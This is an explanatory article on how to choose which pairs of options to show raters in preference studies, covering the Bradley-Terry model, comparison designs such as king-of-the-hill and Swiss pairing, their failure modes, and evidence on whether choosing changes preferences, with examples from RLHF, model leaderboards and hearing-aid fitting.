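# Choosing which pairs to compare when asking people for their preferences

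## What does a comparison of two options tell us?

Pairwise comparison measures preference or quality by showing a person two options at a time and asking which is better. The method goes back to the 1920s, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone used it to study judgement and the mathematician Ernst Zermelo used it to rate chess players. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists wine tasting, the choice of fonts, educational assessment and the ranking of universities among the method's later uses.

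Developers of AI systems rely on comparisons because people often find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), raters compare a language model's outputs. Developers then fit a reward model to predict which output people would prefer, and train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Evaluators also use comparisons. On LMArena, a public website now called Arena, visitors see answers from two unnamed models side by side and vote. By 21 August 2026, its text ranking covered 394 models and used more than 7.9 million votes, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a similar contest among 11 voice systems.

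Those 394 models form 77,421 possible pairs. If the votes were spread evenly, each pair would get about a hundred. Some rule has to choose the pair for each vote, and votes on some pairs are far more informative than votes on others.

### Utility and noisy choice

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma", who had left office years before. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the user preferred that answer. Suppose a rater can choose among four answers to this question. Answer A gives the right name with the advice to check, B gives the right name alone, C gives the right name at the end of a page of history, and D gives the former president.

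Utility is a number that represents how much a rater likes an option. We can only infer it from the rater's choices. Suppose the utilities are 2.94 for A, 1.94 for B, 0.74 for C and 0 for D.

If raters always chose the option with the higher utility, one question would settle each pair. Real choices are noisier. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, put the noise down to subjective criteria, to differences in how much weight people give to each criterion, and to poor perception of small differences. The Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo published in 1928 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952, turns this into a formula. The chance of preferring one option to another is the logistic function of the difference of their utilities:

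P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

Answer A's utility is 1 higher than B's, so a rater picks A over B with probability 0.73. It is 2.20 higher than C's, which gives a probability of 0.90, and 2.94 higher than D's, which gives 0.95. If two answers have equal utility, a rater picks each with probability 0.5. Adding ten to all four utilities would change none of these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only differences in utility.

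In this model, odds multiply along a chain, and every method of asking about fewer pairs depends on this property. The odds of A over B are about 2.7 to 1 and those of B over C about 3.3 to 1. Their product is about 9 to 1, which matches the probability of 0.90 computed above for A against C. Raters who compare A with B and B with C therefore provide evidence about A against C, even if they never see that pair. Hamilton and colleagues, following a 1955 argument by I. J. Good, show that requiring odds to multiply in this way leads to the Bradley–Terry model.

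Thurstone's model uses the normal curve instead of the logistic curve, and the two models usually fit data about equally well. The Elo ratings used in chess are Bradley–Terry utilities on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one and one unit of utility is about 174 points.

The formula describes people only approximately. Raters differ in care and expertise, and Liu and colleagues describe a common repair, which multiplies the utility difference by a reliability figure for each rater. A rater with half the standard reliability would prefer A to C with probability 0.75 instead of 0.90. Choices also depend on which other options are shown. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a choice between trips to Paris and London, both with free coffee, in which 30% choose London.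 Adding a third trip, to London without coffee, can raise the share for London with coffee to 40%, although neither original trip has changed. Showing only two options at a time avoids such decoys, but it does not make the model exact. On pairwise judgements about the shape of voting districts, De Peuter and colleagues measured the misfit of the Bradley–Terry model at 3,432 and that of their own psychological model at 3,276 (lower is better). The improvement is only about 5%, and most work on choosing pairs keeps the simpler formula.

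### Why pairs differ in value

If almost everyone would prefer A to D, learning that one more rater does hardly changes our estimate of the utilities. A choice between two answers that are close in utility is harder to predict, so we learn more from it. Statisticians quantify this difference with Fisher information, which measures how precisely we can estimate an unknown quantity from an observation.

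If A wins with probability p, the slope of the log probability of the rater's choice with respect to the utility difference is 1 − p when A wins and −p when A loses. The average square of this slope is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). After n answers about the same pair, the standard error of the estimated utility difference is therefore roughly 1/√(n·p(1 − p)).

| Utility difference | p | Information, p(1 − p) | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
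|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.20 | about 20 |
| 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.09 | about 44 |
| 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | about 84 |

One answer about A and D therefore gives less than a fifth as much information as an answer about two equal options. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos derive the same expression in a different way, as an approximation to information gain, which is the expected fall in uncertainty from asking a question.

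*Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen, Gao and Zhang, 2021) illustrates the point with four players whose skills are 201, 200, 199 and 0. Players 1 and 2 never meet, so only their games against the others can show which is stronger. Both beat Player 4 every time, so those games don't help. Against Player 3, Player 1 wins 88% of the time and Player 2 only 73%, a difference that shows up with enough games.

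The most even pair is not always the best one to ask about. The formula measures how precisely an answer locates the utility difference, and it takes a lot of precision to tell which of two nearly equal options is ahead. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that a 90% chance of detecting a preference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 2.63/δ² judgements, where δ is the distance of p from one half. That is about 16 judgements for A against C, 49 for A against B, and 731 for a pair with p = 0.56. If p is exactly one half, no finite number is enough (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018, *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*).

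Near-ties are common in model rankings. Lee found that p lay within 0.10 of one half for 17.6% of the model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes on Arena. The gaps can be even smaller at the top of the table. In the last week of November 2026, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 led the overall ranking with 1,527 and 1,520 points, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). A seven-point gap on the Elo scale corresponds to a win rate of 51%, and by Lee's rule it would take about 26,000 direct votes to confirm the order. The leader had only 4,255 votes in total. The order matters to someone who publishes a ranking, but not to someone who only wants a good model and loses almost nothing by picking the wrong one of the two.

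### Three goals that call for different pairs

If A is the best of four options, finding it requires learning that A is better than B, C and D, but not whether C is better than D. Comparing C with D helps only indirectly, by making the estimates of both more precise. Once an option has lost often enough, we can drop it and use the remaining questions to compare the others.

Ranking all the options takes more work than finding the best one, because each neighbouring pair (A and B, B and C, C and D) needs enough evidence to fix its order, including pairs at the bottom that a search for the best would ignore. A perfect ranking also identifies the top few options, but we can know which options are the top few without knowing their order or the order of the rest. Chen and colleagues count a ranking's errors as the number of pairs in the wrong order. Their procedure, like football, sorts players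 into leagues of similar skill using some preliminary games, then estimates skills from games between close opponents.

Training a reward model is a different kind of problem because the model must judge answers that no rater has seen. It does this using features, which are numbers that a language model produces to describe a question and an answer. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open model from Meta, produces 4,096 of them. The reward model has to learn how much weight to give each feature, and a comparison helps only with features on which the two answers differ. For a single feature, Liu and colleagues give the information from a comparison as p(1 − p) multiplied by the square of the difference in that feature. For many features, a matrix replaces the square.

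That extra factor can reverse which of two pairs is more informative. Two answers that differ by 0.1 on a feature may split raters almost evenly, yet the information about the feature's weight is only about 0.0025. Two answers that differ by 2 may produce a lopsided vote with p = 0.9, but the information is 0.36, over a hundred times as much. If two answers are identical, p(1 − p) is at its maximum, but the vote provides no information about what people value. A search for the best answer narrows to a few strong and often similar candidates, so a reward model trained on the resulting data may learn little about what makes an answer bad.

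### Designs and the graphs they draw

The comparison graph has a point for each option and a line for each pair that people have compared. The first requirement is that the graph be connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons links any two options. If raters have compared only A with B and C with D, raising the utilities of both C and D by five changes no predicted choice for those pairs, so the data can't show whether A is better than C. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) assume a connected graph throughout *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* for this reason. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a connected graph is also enough for the estimates to approach the truth as the number of answers grows, but *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) proves that this guarantee fails under looser assumptions about choice. When there are few answers,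 an option may win all its comparisons, and its estimated utility is then infinite because a higher value always fits the data better.

Six designs recur in the literature. The table gives the lines each one draws for 100 options.

| Design | How it chooses pairs | Comparison graph |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Chance picks each pair | Scattered lines, with isolated groups while answers are few |
| All-pairs | Every option meets every other | A complete web of 4,950 lines |
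| Fixed-baseline | Every option meets one reference option, which never changes even if it loses | A star of 99 lines around the reference |
| King-of-the-hill | The winner stays and meets the next challenger | 99 lines forming a star, a chain or a string of stars |
| Swiss | Each round pairs options with similar scores so far | Up to 50 lines a round, increasingly between close rivals |
| Active | A stated measure of value, computed from the answers so far, picks the next pair | No set shape; lines gather where the measure is highest |

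Random pairing is the usual practice in RLHF, according to Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos. It connects the graph slowly. With 100 options, some tend to remain uncompared until about 230 comparisons have been made. The fixed-baseline design is common in automatic evaluation, where a language model replaces the rater. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) describes AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares every model with GPT-4-Turbo. An organiser can draw up the pairs for random, all-pairs and fixed-baseline designs before anyone answers. The other three designs need earlier answers to choose later pairs, so raters or software may have to wait between rounds.

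*SABER-Math* (2026) uses the Swiss design to compare 150 documents, with a language model as judge. The first round pairs documents at random, and after that each document meets the one with the closest number of wins among those it has not yet faced. Chess organisers developed the format to handle many players in few rounds without eliminating anyone. *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (2026) reports an earlier result that, even when the stronger player always wins, three rounds among eight players correctly identify the first and the last but not the order in the middle. Ranking all the players may therefore take more rounds than finding the winner.

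Some connected graphs support better estimates than others. Shah and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error in the estimated utilities, which shrinks as a number computed from the graph grows. This number is zero for a graph in separate pieces and rises as the points become better connected. For the four answers about South Africa, with the same total number of questions spread evenly over the lines, it is 0.67 for the complete web and 0.33 for a star. Two Swiss rounds that pair A with D and B with C, then the winners with each other and the losers with each other, produce a ring, which scores 0.50. A chain scores 0.20, because the difference between its ends is the sum of three separately estimated steps, each with its own error. These figures relate to the accuracy of all the utilities together, and the designs may rank differently if the goal is only to find the best option.

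In the king-of-the-hill design, the shape depends on the order in which the answers arrive. If A comes first and beats every challenger, the lines form a star around A. If the answers arrive from worst to best and the better one wins each time, the lines form the chain D–C–B–A. After the first contest, every new line starts from the current favourite, the option believed best so far, so a favourite that keeps its place by luck can mislead the search.

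## How can keeping the current favourite lead to the wrong answer?

In the simplest king-of-the-hill search, each option enters once and a loser never returns, so ten options need only nine contests. But if the best option loses once, the search can't recover. It can also go wrong when raters make no mistakes, either because the challengers are too similar to the favourite or because a group's preferences are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Even when the search finds the right winner, the answers may provide little information about the other options.

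### Noise can eliminate the best option

Suppose ten options enter in random order and the better option wins each contest with probability 0.75, whichever two options meet. The best option must win every contest from its entry to the end. If it enters last, it has one contest to win and finishes on top with probability 0.75. If it enters fifth, it has six, and the probability falls to 0.75⁶ ≈ 0.18. If it enters first or second, it has nine, and the probability is only 0.75⁹ ≈ 0.075. The average over the ten positions is

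(0.75 + 0.75² + … + 0.75⁹ + 0.75⁹) / 10 ≈ (2.775 + 0.075) / 10 = 0.285

The best option therefore finishes on top only 28.5% of the time. Picking an option blindly would succeed 10% of the time.

An obvious remedy is to ask for several votes in each contest and follow the majority. With five votes, the majority favours the better option with probability

10(0.75)³(0.25)² + 5(0.75)⁴(0.25) + (0.75)⁵ ≈ 0.2637 + 0.3955 + 0.2373 = 0.8965

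If five people vote on each contest, the majority is right with probability 0.8965. Using this in the average instead of 0.75 raises the chance of success to about 58%, but takes 45 judgements instead of nine. Nine votes per contest raise the chance to 77%, which requires 81 judgements.

The best option is much less likely to finish on top in a longer list. With 100 options, it does so only about 3% of the time, because the sum 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + … never exceeds 3. Taking five votes per contest raises this to only 8.7% and requires 495 judgements. Longer lists need more votes per contest because a strong option that enters early has more chances to lose.

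The fixed probability of 0.75 makes the arithmetic easy, but in practice some pairs are much closer than others. The four answers about South Africa's president are a more realistic example. If answer A enters first or second, it must beat all three others, which has probability 0.73 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.625. If it enters last, its probability of winning is about 0.78. Over all orders, A finishes on top 68% of the time, B 23%, and C or D about 8%. Most mistakes therefore pick the second-best answer, which matters little to someone who only wants a good one. For someone who needs the best, *The Sample Complexity of Best-$k$ Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020) analyses a procedure that discards options in rounds and keeps the best with any chosen probability. As in Lee's rule, the expected number of comparisons for each inferior option grows roughly with the inverse square of its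 gap from the best.

These percentages are calculations, but experiments with people show the same kind of error. Houben and Dreschler (2007), in *Interactive fitting of hearing aids*, ran a pilot with six listeners who had normal hearing and five who had hearing loss. A computer played speech under different amplification settings and used each preference to choose the next setting. Each listener completed the search twice. When listeners adjusted low and high frequencies separately, the measurement error between the two runs was 5.0 dB for low frequencies and 5.8 dB for high frequencies.

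At the end, the experimenters compared the final setting with the starting one. Listeners with normal hearing could tell the two apart in 47% of cases, and preferred the final setting in only 40% of those. Listeners with hearing loss could tell them apart in 65% of cases, and preferred the final setting in 60% of those. If the search had reliably moved to better settings, listeners would have preferred the final one nearly every time. Noisy answers may not be the only reason they didn't, because listeners first had to pick out the odd sample from three, and Houben and Dreschler suspect that this task was too hard. In an earlier study, Kuk and Pape had listeners make each comparison three times, and about 80% chose nearly the same setting on a second run. Their procedure took more than 20 minutes, compared with about five in the pilot. The two studies also used different step sizes, so repetition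 may explain only part of the difference in results.

### Small changes can trap the search on a lower peak

In many searches, such as adjusting a setting or revising a text, there is no fixed list of options, and each challenger is a small change to the favourite. This works well if utility rises steadily towards a single best option. It can fail if there is a local maximum, an option better than everything similar to it but not the best overall.

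Suppose the utility of a dial's positions has two peaks, 1 at position 30 and 2 at position 80, with a valley of 0 at position 55, and changes in a straight line between these points. The current favourite is position 30. Position 40 is 10/25 of the way down to the valley, so its utility is 0.6, and the Bradley–Terry model gives it a chance of 1/(1 + exp(0.4)) ≈ 0.40 of beating the favourite. For a more reliable rater, modelled by multiplying every utility difference by five, the chance is 1/(1 + exp(2)) ≈ 0.12.

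| Challenger against favourite | Utility difference | Challenger wins, noisy rater | Challenger wins, reliable rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 against 30 | −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 50 against 40 | −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 60 against 50 | +0.2 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 80 against 30 | +1.0 | 0.73 | 0.99 |

If 40, 50 and 60 challenge in turn, the search crosses the valley only if all three win. The chance of this is 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.55 ≈ 0.09 with the noisy rater and 0.12 × 0.12 × 0.73 ≈ 0.01 with the reliable one. In a direct comparison of 30 with 80, the noisy rater would choose 80, the higher peak, with probability 0.73, and the reliable rater would choose it with probability 0.99. But the search is much less likely to reach 80 with the reliable rater than with the noisy one.

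We can also work out how long the crossing takes on average. Suppose the dial has six positions, 30, 40 and so on up to 80, and the challenger is the neighbour on either side with equal chance (at 30, it is always 40). The expected wait at 30 is 1/0.40 ≈ 2.5 comparisons for the noisy rater. From 40 the search may advance or fall back, so the expected number of comparisons before it first reaches 50 is

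(1 + chance of falling back × previous wait) / chance of advancing ≈ (1 + 0.30 × 2.5) / 0.20 ≈ 8.7

Repeating this calculation for each position and adding the results gives about 44 comparisons for the favourite to reach 80 with the noisy rater, and about 216 with the reliable one. With a rater who never erred, the favourite would stay at 30.

More reliable answers therefore make this failure worse, even though they fix the first one. Majority votes have the same effect. If the noisy rater votes five times in each contest, the chance that 40 beats 30 drops from 0.40 to 0.32. But noise also makes it harder to stay on the right peak. When the favourite is at 80, a challenger at 70 wins 31% of the time with the noisy rater and 2% with the reliable one.

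The theory of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that explore a probability distribution by a sequence of random steps, explains this trade-off. If the search proposes a move from one option to another as often as the reverse, a king-of-the-hill search with Bradley–Terry raters is itself a method of this kind. For any two options a and b,

exp(u_a) × P(b beats a) = exp(u_b) × P(a beats b)

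Over a very long run, moves in the two directions therefore balance when the share of time each option is the favourite is proportional to the exponential of its utility. With the noisy rater, 80 would be the favourite about 2.7 times as often as 30, and with the reliable one, 148 times as often. A reliable rater gives the better final result if the search is long enough, but few people will answer hundreds of questions about one dial.

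*Small-world MCMC and convergence to multi-modal distributions* proves bounds on how fast such chains settle. With only small steps, a chain quickly explores the peak where it starts but takes a long time to reach another. Even a small share of long jumps can greatly shorten that time. *Mental Sampling in Multimodal Representations* (2017) describes a method that runs several chains at different temperatures, with higher temperatures flattening the differences between options. The hot chains cross the valleys between peaks while the cold ones explore the current peak. In these terms, the noisy rater in the example has five times the temperature of the reliable one.

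Keeping the favourite in every pair doesn't by itself lead to the wrong answer. *Sequential Preference-Based Optimization* (Dewancker, Bauer and McCourt, 2018) presents software for problems such as tuning the ride comfort of a driverless car. The software compares each new candidate with the current favourite, but it searches the whole range of settings for the candidate with the largest improvement predicted by a statistical model. On standard test problems, this approach did better than choosing candidates at random. However, the raters were simulated and made no errors except calling small differences ties, so the tests give little evidence of how well the software would work with real people.

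### Have people actually been caught on a lower peak?

The clearest observations come from hearing-aid fitting. Researchers in that field have used paired comparisons for nearly half a century (Tasnim, Ni and colleagues, 2024, *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches for the Personalization of Amplification*). In *Methodological aspects of an adaptive multidirectional pattern search to optimize speech perception* (Franck, Dreschler and Lyzenga, 2004), seven listeners with normal hearing searched for the most comfortable combination of three sound-processing methods. Each method had ten levels, giving 1,000 combinations. Listeners compared the current best setting with three neighbours, one for each method, and the search moved towards whichever neighbours won. It began with steps of four levels, reduced them to two and then one, and enlarged them again if a listener could hear no difference.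 It stopped when it had visited the same setting three times, when one setting had won more than six comparisons, or after 54 comparisons.

Each listener made 14 to 16 such searches, from several starting points and in two kinds of background noise. With only one peak and no error, all of a listener's searches in the same noise would have ended at the same place. For six of the seven listeners, at least half of the searches ended in one cluster. Four listeners also had a second sizeable cluster. For two of these, the clusters matched the two kinds of noise, so the best setting had probably changed with the noise. For the other two, Franck and colleagues concluded that the second cluster was a real peak, but lower than the main one. One of these two listeners ended 11 searches at the main setting, three at the second and two elsewhere. For the other, the counts were eight, four and four.

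Searches that ended in the main cluster stopped after 25 comparisons on average, and those that ended in medium-sized clusters stopped after 30. More than half of those that ended at scattered points ran for 45 or more, close to the limit. A long search is therefore a warning sign, but a search that settles on a lower peak may finish almost as quickly as a successful one, so the only way to detect the error is to search again from a different starting point.

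This evidence is limited because Franck and colleagues identified the optimum by the size of its cluster, which shows where the searches ended but not how strongly the listener would have preferred one end point to the other. For both listeners, the clusters lay about 12 dB apart on a filter that emphasises middle frequencies, which was also the method on which repeated searches agreed least. The listeners' utility may have been nearly flat along that dimension, so the searches could have ended far apart without a valley between them. *OPRA-RS*, a hearing-aid fitting method that uses speech-recognition software in place of a listener, shows how this can happen. Three versions of its search algorithm chose amplification up to 9.3 dB apart, but the recognition scores differed only slightly.

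Ratings provide separate evidence that some people's preferences have several peaks. In a 1996 study by Kuk and Lau, summarised by Franck and colleagues, seven listeners rated the clarity of different settings on a scale, and three of them showed more than one peak. Two earlier studies seemed to find a smooth surface around a single optimum. Keeping the current favourite could therefore trap the search on a lower peak for some listeners and some tasks, but these samples are too small to show how common this is.

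Outside hearing aids, the case rests more on theory. Designers sometimes search for good options with evolutionary algorithms, which combine the best candidates so far and add random changes. These algorithms could in principle get stuck in the same way. *Frequency Fitting Optimization Using Evolutionary Algorithm in Cochlear Implant Users* tested one with 27 adults, who tried 13 frequency settings over three generations. The search was guided by scores on a hearing test rather than by preferences. Participants' recognition of words in noise rose from 41.67% with the default setting to 64.63%. But a search that stops on a lower peak can also improve on its starting point, so the comparison with the default doesn't show whether there was a better setting.

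Local search can still be the right choice. When many settings have to be adjusted at once, there are so many combinations that searching the whole space may find nothing good in the available time. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) compared local and global methods on simulated preference problems. Local methods did especially well in complicated landscapes with many dimensions and steep peaks, and when the search started in a good region. Global methods remained competitive on smoother problems with fewer dimensions. Much of the local methods' advantage was in cumulative regret, which adds up how far each option tried falls short of the best. That measure suits someone who has to use each setting during the search. It can favour a method that quickly finds a fairly good peak over one that spends longer looking for the highest.

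### Cycles let the order of entry decide

Both failures so far assume that every option has a utility and that there is a best one to find. A group of raters may have no such option. Suppose three people rank the options X, Y and Z as follows:

- Rater 1: X, Y, Z
- Rater 2: Y, Z, X
- Rater 3: Z, X, Y

The group prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. No set of utilities can reproduce these preferences, because X would need a higher utility than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X.

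Suppose majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. In a single pass decided by majority vote, the last option to enter then always wins. For example, if Z enters last, it faces X, which has already beaten Y, and Z wins. Whoever sets the order therefore determines the winner, even if everyone reports their preferences truthfully.

Collecting more votes per contest makes the order in which options enter matter more. If one randomly chosen rater decides each contest, each option beats the one below it in the cycle with probability 2/3. The last to enter then wins with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)² ≈ 0.56, because it may meet either of the other two. With five randomly chosen votes per contest, this probability rises to 0.67, and it approaches 1 as the number of votes grows.

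The result can even be an option that everyone considers worse than another. Add an option W, which each rater places immediately below Y:

- Rater 1: X, Y, W, Z
- Rater 2: Y, W, Z, X
- Rater 3: Z, X, Y, W

Suppose the options enter in the order Y, X, Z, W. X beats Y with the votes of raters 1 and 3, Z beats X with those of raters 2 and 3, and W beats Z with those of raters 1 and 2. W wins, although all three raters prefer Y to W. They never compare Y with W because Y was eliminated in the first contest.

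One person can also produce a cycle by judging different pairs on different criteria. Tasnim and colleagues describe an experiment in which 20 listeners liked two hearing-aid settings equally overall but preferred one for understanding speech and the other for comfort. With three settings, a listener who attends to clarity in one pair, comfort in another and loudness in the third could easily prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Franck and colleagues warn that a listener's criterion may also drift during a session.

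If there is a Condorcet winner, an option preferred to every other in head-to-head comparison, it wins a single pass from any position as long as the answers are reliable, even if weaker options form a cycle. Problems arise when no such option exists. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2018) studies algorithms that repeatedly choose a pair, observe which option wins and use the result to choose the next pair. Most earlier algorithms of this kind assume a Condorcet winner, and without one they may fail to reach a decision even after many comparisons.

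There is good evidence that cycles occur in practice, but not that local trapping does. Zoghi and colleagues point to experiments on search engine data, comparing methods of ranking web pages, in which there was regularly no Condorcet winner. They also show that, in realistic situations of this kind, a Condorcet winner rapidly becomes less likely as the number of options grows. They propose looking instead for a Copeland winner, an option that beats the largest number of others. There is always at least one, though there may be several. In the cycle of X, Y and Z, each option beats one other, so all three are Copeland winners, and choosing between them takes a further rule.

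### A dominant favourite wastes questions

Even if the search finds the best option early and keeps it, most of the remaining votes may be predictable. Suppose answer A is the favourite and we also want to know how much better C is than D. If raters compare C and D directly, they choose C with probability p = 0.68, and the vote's information, p(1 − p), is about 0.22. In a king-of-the-hill design with A on top, raters compare C and D only with A. The information is 0.09 for a vote between A and C, and 0.048 for a vote between A and D.

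To estimate the difference between C and D from these votes, we subtract one estimate from the other, and their errors add. With N votes split evenly between the two pairs, the variance of the result (the square of its standard error) is

1/(0.09 × N/2) + 1/(0.048 × N/2) ≈ 64/N

With N direct votes between C and D, the variance would be 1/(0.22 × N) ≈ 4.6/N. Comparing C and D through the favourite therefore takes about 14 times as many votes for the same precision.

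Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of waste on a large scale in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. They had language models judge the responses of 22 other models to the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Each of the 22 was in turn the fixed baseline for the rest. A king-of-the-hill search produces the same kind of comparisons once its favourite stops losing.

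The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, made the worst baseline. It beat all its rivals on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and when two rivals both lose to o3, comparing them with it reveals little about which of them is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted an observation as informative about two models if the judge gave them different verdicts against the baseline. With o3 as the baseline, 45% of observations were informative, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the most informative baseline. Some of the prompts that o3 won against every rival still helped, because the judge also recorded whether each win was slight or clear.

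The loss of information affected the rankings. The researchers compared the ranking from each baseline with one based on all pairs, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau was 0.957 when the baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, and 0.818 when it was o3. Weak models also made poor baselines, because nearly every other model beats them. Agreement with human votes was lower throughout, from 0.324 with o3 to 0.581 with the baseline that matched the votes best.

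Longer tests could make up for a poor baseline, but they would need a large number of prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that 617 informative cases are needed for an 80% chance of detecting that one model is better than another when it wins 55% of those cases. With o3 as the baseline, 45% of prompts are informative, so the test would need 1,372 prompts, almost twice as many as the benchmark contains. Even with the best baseline, it would need 1,012.

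This waste matters for a full ranking or a reward model, but much less when the goal is only to find the best option. *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959) noted that comparing every pair may take more effort than necessary for that goal, and examined knockout tournaments as an alternative.

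## How does the sequence of pairs affect the person judging?

The calculations so far assume that a rater's utilities stay the same during a session. If seeing or choosing an option changes how much the rater likes it, later answers measure something different from earlier ones. A king-of-the-hill design is especially prone to this problem, because the current favourite appears in every pair and the rater has chosen it every time since it became the favourite.

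Suppose answer B about South Africa's president is the favourite and answer A, whose utility is 1 higher, is the challenger. A would normally win with probability 0.73. If each earlier win had added 0.2 to B's utility, five wins would cancel A's lead and reduce its chance to 0.50, and ten wins would reduce it to 0.27. After ten wins, asking the same rater to vote again wouldn't help, because the majority would tend to favour the worse answer. The 0.2 is illustrative, and whether real people show any such effect is disputed.

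### Do people come to like what they have chosen?

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice experiment. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate all the items again. The chosen item's rating usually goes up and the rejected item's goes down. For half a century, psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

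Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that stable preferences would produce the same pattern. Suppose someone rates two posters 7 out of 10, but over many occasions their ratings would average 6.5 for the first and 7.5 for the second. If offered both, they will probably choose the second. Their next ratings will tend to be closer to those averages, so they will rate the chosen poster about one point higher than the rejected one, although they like each as much as before. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, reproduced the pattern in simulated experiments where the true preferences never changed.

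Chen and Risen tested their objection by having participants choose after both ratings. The choice then couldn't have influenced either rating, so any gap had to come from selection. According to *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory*, the gap was about the same in both orders. When Chen and Risen made the choice more important to participants, the gap was larger in the usual order than when the choice came last, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

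Sharot and colleagues used choices that couldn't reveal a preference, in an experiment that Izuma and Murayama describe. Participants believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed up for two milliseconds, but the screen actually showed strings of nonsense letters. Participants later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen, but not to those that a computer had chosen for them.

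Izuma and Murayama combined four studies with suitable controls and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier summary of uncorrected studies. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49. Choosing therefore seems to change liking, though by less than psychologists once thought. But the standard experiment measures ratings after a single choice, and doesn't test what happens when a favourite keeps reappearing.

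### Does a winner gain an advantage in its next contest?

Some experiments replace the second rating with another choice, which is closer to a king-of-the-hill design. In these experiments, an item rejected in one pair tends to lose the next one too. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* disputes that this shows a change in preferences, and counting supports the objection. Suppose a rater has a fixed ranking of A, B and C, always chooses according to it, and is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings. A beats B in three of those rankings. Among these three, A also beats C in two (67%), while B beats C in only one (33%). A good option would be expected to win repeatedly, so a run of wins is not evidence that raters have become attached to it. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* also reports a new experiment in which participants had to compare the items explicitly, and which found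 no change caused by choosing.

Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, avoided the selection problem by using chance to determine whether a lottery was chosen or rejected in its first comparison. Participants from the general population of the United Kingdom chose between lotteries with real money at stake. They first compared each target lottery with one that was either obviously better or obviously worse, so their personal taste didn't determine whether they chose the target. They then compared the target with a new lottery, where each option had advantages over the other. Participants chose previously chosen and previously rejected targets almost equally often in this second comparison, whereas they would have chosen the previously chosen ones more often if choosing a lottery made it more attractive.

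This is similar to comparing the winner of one pair with a new option, but it tests the effect of only one earlier win. Lotteries also have stated prizes and odds, so preferences between them may shift less easily than preferences between sounds or pieces of writing.

Evidence from a longer sequence gives more reason to worry that choosing an item changes how much a person values it. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people each made 210 choices between snacks. Participants had first said how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, from nothing to $3. The researchers fitted a model in which choosing a snack raises its value by a fixed amount and rejecting it lowers its value by the same amount. The best-fitting amount averaged $0.18. Some of that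 effect could come from Chen and Risen's problem, because the stated prices are noisy and each choice helps to correct them.

Participants saw some pairs twice, and their two answers agreed less often when more choices came between them. This suggests that the values, the amount of noise, or both changed during the session, since otherwise the interval would have made no difference. Tiredness may explain part of the decline, because the second of two widely separated answers must come late in the session. Each snack appeared only seven times, or about once every 30 choices, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a favourite that appears in every pair.

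The designer can avoid the problem by giving each of the favourite's comparisons to a different person, so that nobody has judged it before. This isn't possible when learning one person's taste, as in fitting a hearing aid. In that case, the designer can insert pairs without the favourite between its appearances. These pairs also compare the other options with each other, which a king-of-the-hill search does too rarely.

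It is unclear how long the break should be. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes two studies of how long the difference between chosen and rejected items lasts. In a study of books, the difference stayed constant for 30 minutes. In a study of jobs, it was present after 15 minutes but not after 90. Both studies measured the effect without Chen and Risen's correction. If they are right about the timing, a few other pairs in between won't erase an effect of choosing.

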